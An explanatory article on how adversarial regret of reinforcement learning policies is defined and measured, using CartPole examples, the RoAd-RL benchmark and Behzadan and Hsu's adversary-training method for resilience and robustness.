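# Measuring the adversarial regret of reinforcement learning policies in training and on held-out episodes

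## Policies, adversaries and the meaning of regret

Adversarial regret is the reward that a decision-making program trained by reinforcement learning loses when something deliberately interferes with it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Engineers have used this approach to play games, control robots, drive simulated cars and manage energy use. Many of the resulting programs are fragile. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) note in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a small, bounded change to what a program observes, whether from sensor noise or an attacker, can greatly reduce its performance.

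To measure that drop, a researcher runs the program undisturbed, runs it again with interference, and subtracts the second score from the first. The result depends on how the researcher scores a run, what the interference is allowed to do, and whether the adversary had finished learning before the measurement.

### Policies, episodes and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in a loop. At every time step the agent receives an observation, its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) selects an action, and the environment changes its state and produces a reward. The observation may be an incomplete or noisy view of the state, which is the full condition of the environment. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

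Many algorithms discount the sum of rewards so that later rewards count less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favours policies that reach their goals quickly. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 can expect to last on the order of 100 steps.

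The starting state, the environment and the policy itself can all involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Its expected return, also called its value, is the average return over all these sources of chance. Researchers have to estimate it from a finite number of episodes, except in problems small enough to solve exactly.

A standard small test bed is CartPole, a simulation of a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the widely used simulation library Gymnasium, gives the rules. The policy observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step it pushes the cart left or right and earns one point, including on the last step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre,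 or after 500 steps. The return is therefore the number of steps in the episode, at most 500.

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws each of the four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05. Fixing the random seed reproduces the draw, so a researcher can start two runs from the same position. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives the short loop of code that computes the score. The loop reads the observation, chooses an action, adds the reward to a running total, and repeats until the pole falls or time runs out.

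### What an adversary may touch, and how much

An adversary is anything that interferes with the policy under test, called the target policy, in order to lower its return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies adversaries by where in the loop they interfere and illustrates several types with a self-driving car changing lanes. An adversary with access to the observations falsifies the sensor readings but leaves the real traffic unchanged. One with access to the actions alters the steering, so that when the car chooses an angle α, the wheels turn by α + ε. One that controls the environment can change the speed of the surrounding vehicles during the manoeuvre, or shift their positions just before or after it.

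An adversary's false observation does damage only if it changes what the policy decides, whereas a change to the environment affects everything afterwards, whatever the policy does next. In CartPole, an adversary might report a pole that leans right as leaning left, or turn a push to the left into a push to the right.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add two more targets, the reward signal and the model's parameters. A finished policy no longer uses rewards, so tampering with them works only during training and does not belong in a test of the finished policy.

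Any policy fails against an adversary without limits, so an informative test has to fix a budget, meaning a cap on how much the adversary may interfere. Some budgets count interventions. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, define theirs by one or more of three quantities: the maximum number of features altered in an observation, the maximum number of observations altered, and the probability of altering any given observation. Other budgets limit the size of each change. Andam and colleagues let the adversary act at every step but move each component of the observation by at most ε. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of limit. In their example, changing the number on a speed limit sign is within the budget because it may escape notice,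 but turning the sign into a stop sign exceeds it because the change is easy to spot.

How much a size limit restricts the adversary depends on each feature's units and range. In CartPole, the simulator records the pole's angle in radians, so ε = 0.05 lets the adversary misreport the lean by almost three degrees, about a quarter of the lean that ends the episode. Applied to the cart's position, the same ε is only about a fiftieth of the distance from the center to the edge. For this reason, Schott and colleagues describe separate budgets for each feature when the features have different scales.

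An adversary's budget can also be too large for regret to be informative. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even if the adversary hides nearly everything. But if the adversary can also corrupt everything on the bridge and there is no other route, no amount of training will produce a policy that can cross. A large regret in that setting reflects the budget rather than the policy, because even the best possible policy would have a regret just as large. If the adversary is too weak, fragile and robust policies look alike.

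### Adversarial regret

Behzadan and Hsu define adversarial regret at time T as the return of the undisturbed agent at that time minus the return of the disturbed one:

regret(T) = nominal return(T) − attacked return(T)

Suppose a CartPole policy balances the pole for the full 500 steps without interference, and an adversary makes it drop the pole at step 120. The nominal return is 500, the attacked return is 120, and the regret is 380.

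Regret depends on the choice of T, which may be the end of the episode or any earlier horizon. In the same pair of runs, the regret is zero at step 100, when both poles are still up, and 180 at step 300. Discounting also changes the result. With γ = 0.99, the undisturbed run has a return of about 99 and the attacked run about 70, so the loss is about 29 per cent instead of 76 per cent. The limit on episode length matters too. An older version of CartPole stops at 200 steps, so the same policy falling at step 120 would have a regret of 80.

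In CartPole, the regret can never exceed the nominal return, because the worst possible score is close to zero. Other tasks allow large negative returns. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked policies that make simulated robots run forward. An earlier strong attack left the robots stationary, with a small positive return of less than a tenth of the nominal return. Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary that made the robots move backwards and collect a large negative return, so the regret exceeded the nominal return.

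Regret can also be negative, because a perturbation can push an imperfect policy towards a better one. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that altered the images in Space Invaders frame by frame to make an agent playing the game carry out a different policy. The agent's score rose substantially.

Other definitions also take a difference, but between different quantities. Behzadan and Hsu subtract one return from another, which makes sense for a single pair of runs. Belaire and colleagues subtract expected values, so their regret is a property of the policy and the adversary together and does not vary from episode to episode. Andam and colleagues use the gap between the policy's expected return and its expected return under the strongest adversary that the budget allows. This gap cannot usually be computed, and any adversary a researcher can build gives a regret that is at most as large.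 A low measured regret can therefore come from either a robust policy or a weak adversary. Some researchers also replace the nominal return with another reference, such as the best return that any policy could achieve under the same attack.

In online learning, a learner makes a long series of choices and sees the result of each. Its regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word in this sense for an adversary, so the regret describes how well the adversary learned rather than how much a finished policy loses under attack.

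### Three activities called training

The literature uses "training" for three activities, and a regret figure means something different depending on which of them produced it.

The researcher first trains the target policy alone in an undisturbed environment until its return stops improving, and then freezes it. This stage yields no regret value because no adversary is present. The frozen policy is the one to be tested, and fresh runs of it give the nominal return.

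In adversary training, the target policy stays frozen while the adversary learns. In their 2024 survey, Schott and colleagues describe a loop that starts with a trained agent and an untrained adversary. The adversary interferes for a number of episodes and is updated on the results, and this repeats until it stops improving. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the adversary, because the frozen policy can be treated as part of the adversary's environment, with the adversary receiving −r whenever the agent receives r. Training the adversary requires running the policy but not access to its internal workings.

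Every episode of adversary training ends with an attacked return, so a researcher can measure regret at any point. During this training, the policy is fixed but the adversary keeps changing, and early measurements come from an adversary that has barely learned anything. Once training ends, the researcher can freeze the adversary too and run the pair on held-out episodes, which neither has used for learning. The benchmark of Behzadan and Hsu reports figures from both stages. Some attacks involve no learning because they compute a new harmful perturbation at each step from the policy's gradients, so their regret can be measured only on held-out episodes.

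In co-training, both the agent and the adversary learn, with the aim of producing a more robust policy. Zhang and colleagues alternate between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent. This doubles the number of training steps, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a study of power-system controllers, states that the adversary's budget must let it cause significant adversarial regret without preventing the agent from learning.

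The loss logged during co-training depends on the current agent and adversary, both of which are still changing. It rises when the adversary gets ahead and falls when the agent catches up, so a low value may mean only that the adversary is currently behind. Sometimes the two also train under different budgets. The implementation in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trains the adversary with the full budget but gathers the agent's experience under a scheduled budget, to help the agent converge. While the scheduled budget is below its maximum, the agent's log will tend to understate the loss under the full budget.

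A co-trained policy therefore needs a separate test, which means freezing it, training a new adversary against it, and measuring its regret on held-out episodes. Reusing the old adversary can make the policy look more robust than it is. Schott and colleagues warn in their survey that an agent trained against one fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's perturbations and stay vulnerable to others.

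A policy's reported regret of 380 could be the loss in one episode, the largest loss seen while the adversary was learning, or an average over a hundred later runs. Readers need to know which kind of regret the researcher computed, which adversary and budget they used, which episodes supplied the returns, and whether the figure is a mean, a maximum or an average over the worst few per cent.

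## The return that regret is measured against

Regret is a reference return minus the return under attack, so its value depends on which reference return the researcher chooses. In the formulas below, J(π) is the expected return of a policy π with no adversary, and J(π, ν) is its expected return while an adversary ν interferes.

### The policy's own nominal return

The most common reference is what the target policy earns undisturbed:

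regret = J(π) − J(π, ν)

Measuring regret against a policy's own return without the adversary shows how much a given adversary lowers that return. This baseline suits someone who has already deployed the policy and wants to know how an attack would affect it.

The two terms of the regret can start from different states. Two runs with the same random seed start from the same state, but Belaire and colleagues evaluate both terms at the state the agent observes. If the adversary falsifies the first observation in CartPole, the agent may see an upright pole while the real one leans. The nominal value is then that of the upright pole and the attacked value that of the leaning one, so part of the regret comes from the harder starting state.

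A bigger problem is that regret can make a weak policy look more robust than a strong one. Suppose a strong CartPole policy balances the pole for all 500 steps undisturbed and for 200 under attack, while a weak policy balances it for 40 steps undisturbed and 25 under the same attack. Their regrets are 300 and 15, so the weak policy looks twenty times as robust, although it earns an eighth as much under attack. Its regret can't exceed its undisturbed return of 40, and a policy that dropped the pole almost at once would have a regret close to zero.

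*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes a method that switches a drone between several trained policies while it is under attack. Its analysis treats the policy whose values shift least between clean and attacked conditions as optimal. That is reasonable if all the candidates fly about equally well without an attack, but a policy that flew equally badly in both conditions would also count as optimal.

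### The highest possible score

A fixed ceiling removes the weak policy's advantage:

regret = R_max − J(π, ν)

Here R_max is the best score the task allows, which is 500 in CartPole. The strong policy's regret is still 300, but the weak policy's is now 475, because it scores 460 points below R_max with no adversary present and loses another 15 under attack. Regret against R_max measures how far the attacked policy's score falls below the maximum, so it mixes poor skill with fragility.

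Behzadan and Hsu define regret using the nominal return, but they reward their adversary at the end of each episode with R_max minus the target's score. They describe R_max both as the maximum achievable score and as the highest return the target policy has achieved. These are equal for a CartPole policy that reaches 500 but differ for one that never does. The choice of reference hardly matters while an adversary trains against one frozen policy, because the adversary cannot change it, but it does matter when comparing two policies.

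### The best policy for the environment

Often no policy can reach the ceiling, for example because some starting positions are hopeless. The natural replacement is the best return that any policy could earn in that environment, written E:

regret = max over π′ of J_E(π′) − J_E(π)

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives this formula for the problem of deciding whom to treat when the data may be misleading about the treatment's effect. The maximum runs over a permitted class of policies, and the goal is to find the policy that minimises the largest regret across all plausible environments. When the data are consistent with the treatment either helping or harming, that policy randomises, because always treating and never treating could both lead to large regret.

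With this reference, even an excellent policy can have positive regret. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) studies games between teams in which one team does not know its opponent's type. The reference for each type is the best response of a team that knows the type. A team that cannot tell the types apart cannot play the best response to all of them, so some of its regret comes from missing information. The best return is also hard to compute, and researchers who let an adversary design the environment have to estimate it.

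### Other policies under the same attack

The narrow bridge in the previous section, which no policy can cross if the adversary hides everything, gives every policy a large regret against its nominal return. Comparing the policy with other policies under the same attack removes that unavoidable loss:

regret = max over π′ in Π of J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν)

Π is the class of policies that the researcher allows as alternatives. On the bridge, this regret is zero because no other policy in Π would have crossed either.

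Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, use this reference over a series of T test episodes. The defender picks a policy πₜ before each episode, the attacker picks any attack νₜ, and the regret is

Regret(T) = max over π in Π of Σₜ [J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ)]

They prove that if Π is a general class of policies, no algorithm can efficiently guarantee that this total grows more slowly than T. They therefore train a small set of N policies in advance and take the reference from that set. The expected regret per episode is then at most 2H√(N log N / T), where H is the number of steps in an episode and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. With four policies and 800 episodes, the bound is about 17 per cent of the highest possible return.

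Part of that improvement comes from a weaker reference, since the best of four policies may be much worse than the best of all policies. To account for this, Liu and colleagues define a gap, the largest amount by which the full class could beat the small set under any single attack. The regret per episode against the full class is at most this gap plus the regret per episode against the small set.

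A researcher can also choose one particular policy as the reference:

regret = J(π_ref, ν) − J(π, ν)

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) measure the regret of a self-driving planner, the program that chooses a car's path, against a frozen copy from before it trained against adversarial traffic. A positive regret means that the retrained planner does worse than the original under the same attack. They chose this reference because some traffic scenes are hard for any planner, and a low score there shows little about the planner's weaknesses. If both versions crash in a hopeless scene, the score is low but the regret is zero.

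The table applies the references to the two CartPole policies, assuming that the best policy in the class lasts 350 steps against the same adversary and that the chosen reference policy lasts 150.

| Reference return | Value | Regret of strong policy (attacked return 200) | Regret of weak policy (attacked return 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own nominal return | 500 and 40 | 300 | 15 |
| Highest possible score | 500 | 300 | 475 |
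| Best policy in the class, same attack | 350 | 150 | 325 |
| Reference policy, same attack | 150 | −50 | 125 |

With any reference that both policies share, the weak policy's regret is exactly 175 points higher, which is the difference between their attacked returns. On a single task, a shared reference therefore ranks policies in the same order as their attacked returns, and only measuring each policy against its own nominal return can reverse that order. The choice of shared reference still matters when a researcher averages over the worst scenes, because it determines which scenes count as worst.

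### Policy regret, when the adversary adapts

The same-attack comparison assumes that the adversary would have behaved the same way against a different policy. This assumption fails if the adversary learns. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car among human drivers who adjust to how it drives. Those drivers would behave differently around a more cautious car.

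Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, under the responses that this other policy would have provoked. For a frozen policy and an adversary that has finished adapting, Arora's definition comes down to

policy regret per episode = max over π′ of J(π′, ν(π′)) − J(π, ν(π))

where ν(π) is the adversary's settled response to π. Suppose the CartPole adversary learned its attack against the strong policy, and the rival that lasts 350 steps has never faced an adversary of its own. The same-attack regret is 150. If retraining the adversary against the rival cut its return to 220, and no other policy did better, the policy regret would be 20. Most of the 150 came from an attack tailored to the strong policy.

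If the adversary always settles on the most damaging attack within its budget, policy regret per episode equals the gap between the best worst-case return any policy can secure and the worst-case return of the policy under test. Liu and colleagues call this gap exploitability. Arora assumes an adversary that reacts only to the learner's last m policies. If the adversary has unlimited memory, no learner can keep its total policy regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

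### Regret as a training objective

Several methods for training robust policies minimise some form of regret, so each contains a definition of it. Belaire and colleagues would ideally find the policy whose largest regret over all adversaries is smallest, but that requires a search through a potentially infinite set of adversaries. They replace it with a sum over time steps, in which each step contributes

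R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a)

Here z is the state the agent observes, a is the action it takes, and N(z) is the set of true states that the adversary could have disguised as z. The reference is the reward a would earn if z were the true state. The two terms differ only in the state, so the regret does not compare a with the best available action. A driving policy with low total regret leaves enough room around other vehicles that an error in their reported positions reduces its reward only slightly.

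The approximation uses only immediate rewards, so it misses damage that comes later. In CartPole every step gives one point whatever the state, so each term is zero, even for a policy that loses 380 points to an attack. Belaire and colleagues report a related weakness in Pong, where rewards are sparse. One of their methods learned a policy that scored 21 without an attack but only 14 under attack. They attribute the method's limitations to training samples that carry little information when most rewards are the same. Their other method, which uses a different learning algorithm, scored 20.1 under the same attack.

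A policy that minimised regret alone could simply earn nothing, so these methods also reward nominal return. If the weight on regret is λ, the objective is

J(π) − λ[J(π) − J(π, ν)] = (1 − λ)J(π) + λJ(π, ν)

When λ is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of nominal and attacked return. When λ is above 1, the weight on nominal return is negative, which rewards the policy for doing worse when it isn't attacked.

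Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) use this kind of objective in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, but compute the attacked value from the agent's beliefs about the true state. They minimise an approximation to the difference and bound its error by γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ measures how much the attack changes the probabilities of what the agent sees next. With γ = 0.99 and Ξ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99K, so the guarantee is weak over long horizons.

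*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* estimates the attacked return without running attacks. The method bounds how far a permitted perturbation can move the policy's output, derives the worst-case probability of each action, and reweights the episodes already collected. It defines two penalties based on regret. One squares the difference between the nominal return and the estimated worst-case return, so a regret of −50 is penalised as much as a regret of 50. The other penalises only positive regret, because early in training the estimated worst-case return can exceed the nominal one.

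### Negative regret in the RoAd-RL benchmark

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) is a benchmark that shows how a weak policy affects measured regret. It covers six agents, trained with three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on two tasks, landing a small spacecraft in LunarLander and driving in traffic in Highway. Each agent was tested with no attack and under three attacks. FGSM changes the observation in one step, PGD refines the change over ten steps, and JSMA alters only the most influential features. The benchmark also includes defences that process the observation before the policy receives it, such as averaging recent observations.

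Mohan and colleagues combined 6 agents, 4 attack settings and 8 defence settings, for 192 configurations. The protocol lists only seven defence settings, including no defence, and the results cover those seven. The eighth is probably a clipping defence that appears elsewhere in the paper. They ran each configuration at five perturbation sizes (ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05), with 3 random seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each size, for 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 in total.

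They summarise each configuration by plotting return against ε, taking the area under the curve, and dividing by the area for the clean, unattacked run:

normalised AUC = area under the attacked curve ÷ area under the clean curve

The nominal return does not depend on ε, so this is the average attacked return across perturbation sizes divided by the nominal return. One minus the result is the average regret as a share of the nominal return. The five sizes are unevenly spaced, so they have unequal weights. If straight lines join the points, ε = 0.025 contributes 40 per cent of the area, ε = 0.05 contributes 25 per cent, and the unattacked point at ε = 0 contributes 5 per cent.

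Without a defence, DQN scored 0.793 under FGSM on LunarLander, so it lost about a fifth of its return. SAC scored 0.590 under PGD. PPO scored 1.282, 1.428 and 1.471 under the three attacks, so its regret was negative. Mohan and colleagues describe the PPO agent as close to a random baseline and do not regard its gains as robustness. They suggest that small perturbations acted as noise that happened to help, and the agent's performance collapsed under larger ones.

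Mohan and colleagues report only ratios, not clean evaluation returns, so it is hard to tell how low the PPO agent's clean return was. They do list the best average reward over any 200 consecutive training episodes, which is 122.5 for PPO on LunarLander, 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. But the denominator of the normalised AUC comes from clean runs in the evaluation, not from these figures. The software's page on the Python package index, *RoAd-RL*, likewise includes ε = 0 in its example sweep and lists a separate script for measuring clean rewards.

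The ratios themselves suggest that 122.5 is far too high for PPO's clean return. A defence that clips outlying observations gave PPO a normalised AUC of −16.7 under JSMA, which would mean an average return of about −2,050 if the clean return were 122.5. The same defence gave DQN a ratio of about −0.5, or roughly −136 points if DQN's clean return was near that of its best training window. A second defence, which detects suspicious observations, gave ratios of −11.7 for PPO and about −2.0 for DQN. If the two defences pushed PPO's return about as low as DQN's, PPO's clean return was between 8 and 47. At a clean return of 30, the ratio of 1.471 is a gain of only 14 points.

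On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, including the detector that cut SAC's score on the same task to below 0.2. PPO's regret of zero could mean that the agent is very robust, or that it chooses much the same actions whatever it observes.

The choice of denominator also affects how the defences score. Mohan and colleagues divide by the clean return of the undefended agent, so a defence that damages the agent lowers the ratio. The detector lowered SAC's score on Highway from about 1.0 to between 0.15 and 0.17, although the attacks alone had almost no effect. Dividing by the defended agent's own clean return would have hidden much of this damage, because the defence would have lowered both returns.

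### Dividing by nominal return or by score range

Researchers divide regret by something because raw points do not compare across tasks. A loss of 300 is severe in CartPole and minor for a simulated robot that earns 5,000. Dividing by the nominal return gives the fraction lost:

fraction lost = [J(π) − J(π, ν)] / J(π)

Expressing regret as a fraction of the nominal return still favours the weak CartPole policy, which loses 37.5 per cent while the strong one loses 60 per cent. The fraction also becomes unstable when the nominal return is near zero, as it does for the PPO agent, and changes sign when the nominal return is negative. If an agent earns −50 undisturbed and −100 under attack, the attacked return is twice the nominal one, and a reader who takes ratios above 1 as improvement would wrongly conclude that the attack helped. Adding a constant bonus to every episode also changes the fraction,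 even though the policy behaves the same.

The alternative is to divide by the distance between the highest and lowest possible scores:

scaled regret = [J(π) − J(π, ν)] / (R_max − R_min)

This version is unaffected by a constant bonus and still works when the nominal return is negative. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Belaire and colleagues report that an attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's score from 21 to −20. That loss is 195 per cent of the nominal return, which is hard to interpret, but 98 per cent of the range, which is close to the most the agent could lose.

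Many tasks have no such range. The simulated robots that Zhang and colleagues made move backwards had no obvious lowest return, and a researcher who used the lowest return seen so far would have to rescale every earlier result whenever someone found a stronger attack. The range also doesn't help with weak policies, since the two CartPole policies have scaled regrets of 0.6 and 0.03.

### Printing the two returns beside the regret

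Any report of regret should therefore also give the nominal and attacked returns, which cannot be recovered from the regret alone. From these, a reader can work out the fraction lost and, where the ceiling is known, the distance from it. Comparing the policy with another under the same attack also requires the other policy's attacked return.

Belaire and colleagues report returns with and without an attack. On a simulated highway, their RAD-PPO method's return fell from 21.01 to 20.59 under a trained adversary, a regret of 0.42, while their RAD-DRN method's return fell from 24.85 to 22.65, a regret of 2.20. RAD-DRN had more than five times the regret of RAD-PPO but earned more both with and without the attack.

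Nie and colleagues tested seven driving planners in ordinary and adversarial traffic. PDM-Closed had the smallest drop in score, from 65.45 to 64.20. Plan-R1 had the largest, from 75.86 to 71.71, but still scored more than seven points higher than PDM-Closed in adversarial traffic.

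## Training an adversary to measure the regret of a fixed policy

Every form of regret in the previous section includes an attacked return, which depends on how good the attack is. In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu proposed training an adversary to find the attack, and recording how much the trained adversary reduces the return and how often it interferes.

Most earlier tests relied on a particular technique for falsifying observations, so their results held only for that technique. They also didn't separate how easily an altered observation leads the policy to a wrong action from how much damage that action does. Behzadan and Hsu measure only the damage. They assume an adversary that always succeeds, so whenever it interferes, the target takes the action the adversary picked. This makes the benchmark independent of any attack technique, but a policy that is hard to fool scores no better. The size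 limit ε from the first section doesn't apply either, so the benchmark counts only the number of perturbations.

### Resilience and robustness

Behzadan and Hsu define resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the largest possible loss of return. They define robustness as the largest regret that an adversary can cause with at most δ perturbations. Higher resilience is better, but a higher robustness value is worse because it measures lost return.

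A single curve contains both quantities. Let L(n) be the largest expected regret that any adversary can cause with at most n perturbations per episode. L(0) is zero, and L(n) never falls as n grows, because an adversary can always leave part of its budget unspent. The curve eventually flattens out at the largest possible loss, L_max. Then

robustness = L(δ)

resilience = smallest n for which L(n) = L_max

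Resilience and regret under a fixed budget can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A loses 400 points to a single perturbation but needs nine to lose the full 492, while policy B loses nothing until the seventh perturbation, when it loses everything. A is more resilient because it takes nine perturbations to fail completely, compared with seven for B. But with a budget of five perturbations, A loses at least 400 points and B loses none.

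### The adversary's choices and its reward

At each step, the adversary observes the environment's state and the action the target is about to take, then either leaves the action alone or replaces it. When every replacement carries the same penalty, Behzadan and Hsu allow only the action with the lowest Q-value as a replacement. A Q-value is an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Because the adversary may interfere again later, the action with the lowest Q-value is not always the most damaging replacement in a task with many actions. CartPole has only two actions, so the adversary can only reverse the push or leave it alone.

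The adversary receives nothing when it leaves the action alone and pays a cost c when it interferes. With its final reward of R_max minus the target's score, this adds up over a whole episode to

adversary's reward = (R_max − target's return) − c × number of perturbations

In CartPole, R_max is 500, and Behzadan and Hsu set c to 1. An adversary that makes the pole fall at step 8 with seven perturbations earns 492 − 7 = 485. One that never interferes with a perfect policy earns zero. The penalty c has to be small for the measurement to work. At c = 100, the penalty for seven perturbations would be 700 points, and the best adversary would do nothing.

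The definition of resilience puts the loss first and the number of perturbations second, whereas the reward adds the two together. With c = 1 and without discounting, a fall at step 8 after seven perturbations earns the same 485 points as a fall at step 9 after six. But the adversary's discount factor is 0.99, so the final reward is worth 458.6 points at the start of the episode for a fall at step 8 and only 453.1 for a fall at step 9. This difference of 5.5 points is larger than the one-point penalty for a perturbation. The best adversary therefore ends the episode as fast as it can and skips a perturbation only where that doesn't delay the fall, which is close to the ordering in the definition.

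### When training stops and what the researcher reports

Behzadan and Hsu state two stopping rules. Their general procedure ends training once the average regret over 200 episodes stays constant. Their experiments used a stricter rule, which required the regret to reach its maximum and the 100-episode average of the number of perturbations to stay nearly stable for 200 episodes. They also capped training at 100,000 time steps.

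The stricter rule is better for measuring resilience. Once the adversary reliably topples the pole within nine steps, the regret hardly changes, but the adversary may still be learning which perturbations it can do without. A rule based only on regret could therefore stop the training too early, and the researcher would report too many perturbations. Neither rule can show whether the adversary has found the best attack or is stuck on a mediocre one, since the regret is flat in both cases. The stricter rule also requires the researcher to know the maximum regret, which is easy when the adversary can force an almost immediate fall but hard when a budget prevents this.

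For resilience, the researcher reports the attacked return and the maximum regret from training. The researcher then runs the trained adversary against the target for N more episodes, adds up the cost of the perturbations in each, and reports the average as the policy's mean resilience. With c = 1, this is the average number of perturbations. For robustness, the researcher reports the maximum regret from training, and reports the average regret over the N later episodes as the policy's mean robustness.

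*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later survey, gives the same definition of resilience, but the last step of its procedure averages the "adversarial return" instead of the number of perturbations. That term could mean the target's return under attack or the adversary's own reward. Two published resilience figures may therefore measure different quantities.

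### The CartPole results

Behzadan and Hsu trained three CartPole policies, one with DQN for 100,000 time steps, one with A2C for 500,000 and one with PPO2, a version of PPO, for a million. DQN learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. A2C and PPO2 train a policy alongside an estimate of the expected return from each state. Every adversary was a DQN agent. Behzadan and Hsu do not report the number of test episodes, but their plots of when the adversaries interfered cover 100 runs for each target.

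| Target policy | Maximum regret, training | Average regret, training | Average regret, test | Average perturbations, training | Average perturbations, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 492 | 491.24 | 491.15 | 7.13 | 6.95 |
| A2C | 492 | 491.44 | 488.16 | 7.69 | 8.71 |
| PPO2 | 492 | 491.72 | 490.47 | 7.49 | 7.72 |

The maximum regret is 492 for all three policies. If the undisturbed return is 500, the pole fell at step 8 in the worst episode of each training run. The policies came from three different learning algorithms, which suggests that the shared maximum depends on the cart and pole rather than on the policies. Even if every push goes the wrong way, the pole needs some time to lean past 12 degrees. The maximum also reflects the starting position most favorable to the adversary, because Gymnasium's random start can tilt the pole nearly a quarter of the way to 12 degrees.

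The average regrets are also close to this ceiling. They differ by less than half a point in training and by three points out of 500 (0.6 per cent) at test. Most of the difference between the policies is hard to see in the regrets, because each one is a small number subtracted from a large one. The difference is clearer in the episode lengths under attack. At test the pole stayed up for about 8.9 steps with the DQN policy, 9.5 with PPO2 and 11.8 with A2C, so the A2C policy lasted about a third longer than the DQN policy.

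The DQN policy has the smallest average regret in training, so it looks the most robust, but it has the largest at test. The training averages are so close together that a shift of a fraction of a point is enough to reorder the policies.

The policies rank in the same order by number of perturbations in training and at test, with DQN lowest, then PPO2, then A2C. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that DQN is the least resilient policy and A2C the most. The gap between DQN and A2C grows from 0.56 perturbations in training to 1.76 at test. This does not show that the A2C policy became more resilient, because its adversary attacked less efficiently at test. The adversary used 8.71 perturbations per episode to cause a regret of 488.16, although 7.69 had been enough to cause 491.44 in training.

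The way the adversary picks its replacement action may also inflate the numbers for A2C and PPO2. A DQN policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so in CartPole the action with the lowest Q-value is always the opposite push. The other two algorithms do not learn Q-values, so Behzadan and Hsu compute them from the value estimate V, as

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The policy does not choose its actions from V, so the two can disagree. When they do, the action with the lowest computed Q-value may be the one the policy was about to take, and the adversary pays for a perturbation that changes nothing. This would raise the number of perturbations for A2C and PPO2 but not for DQN, which matches the ranking, although the paper does not say how often it happened.

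Behzadan and Hsu report no measure of spread, such as a standard deviation, so a reader cannot tell whether the differences are due to chance. At test, the A2C policy lasted 2.99 steps longer than the DQN policy on average, or 299 steps in total over 100 episodes. A single episode in which the adversary failed and the pole stayed up for about 300 steps could account for the whole difference.

The plots also show that the adversaries interfered mostly in the first steps of an episode. Behzadan and Hsu note that this contradicts the assumption by Lin and colleagues that perturbations are most effective near the end of an episode. In CartPole, though, an attacked episode lasts about nine steps, and the adversary has no reason to wait because its budget is unlimited.

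### Why a tighter budget separates the policies

The robustness benchmark also limits the adversary to a budget of δ perturbations. Behzadan and Hsu tried δ = 10 and δ = 5. They expected a budget of 10 to make little difference, because about 7.5 perturbations are enough to cause the maximum loss, and the adversaries did converge to about the same number of perturbations as before. With a budget of 5, the results differed among the three policies.

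| Target policy | Regret in training, no budget | Regret in training, budget of 5 | Steps survived, budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 491.24 | 462.5 | 37.5 |
| A2C | 491.44 | 224 | 276 |
| PPO2 | 491.72 | 268.2 | 231.8 |

Without a budget, the adversary decided most of the actions, interfering at test in 79 per cent of the steps against DQN, 81 per cent against PPO2 and 74 per cent against A2C. The target's skill therefore had little effect on the result, and the regret mostly measured how fast a pole falls.

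An adversary limited to five perturbations has to stop before the pole is down. The target then regains control with the pole leaning and the cart moving, and the regret depends on whether it can recover. A policy trained only on nearly upright poles may never have seen such a state. Under this limit, the A2C policy survived more than seven times as long as the DQN policy, although the unlimited adversary had toppled both in about nine steps.

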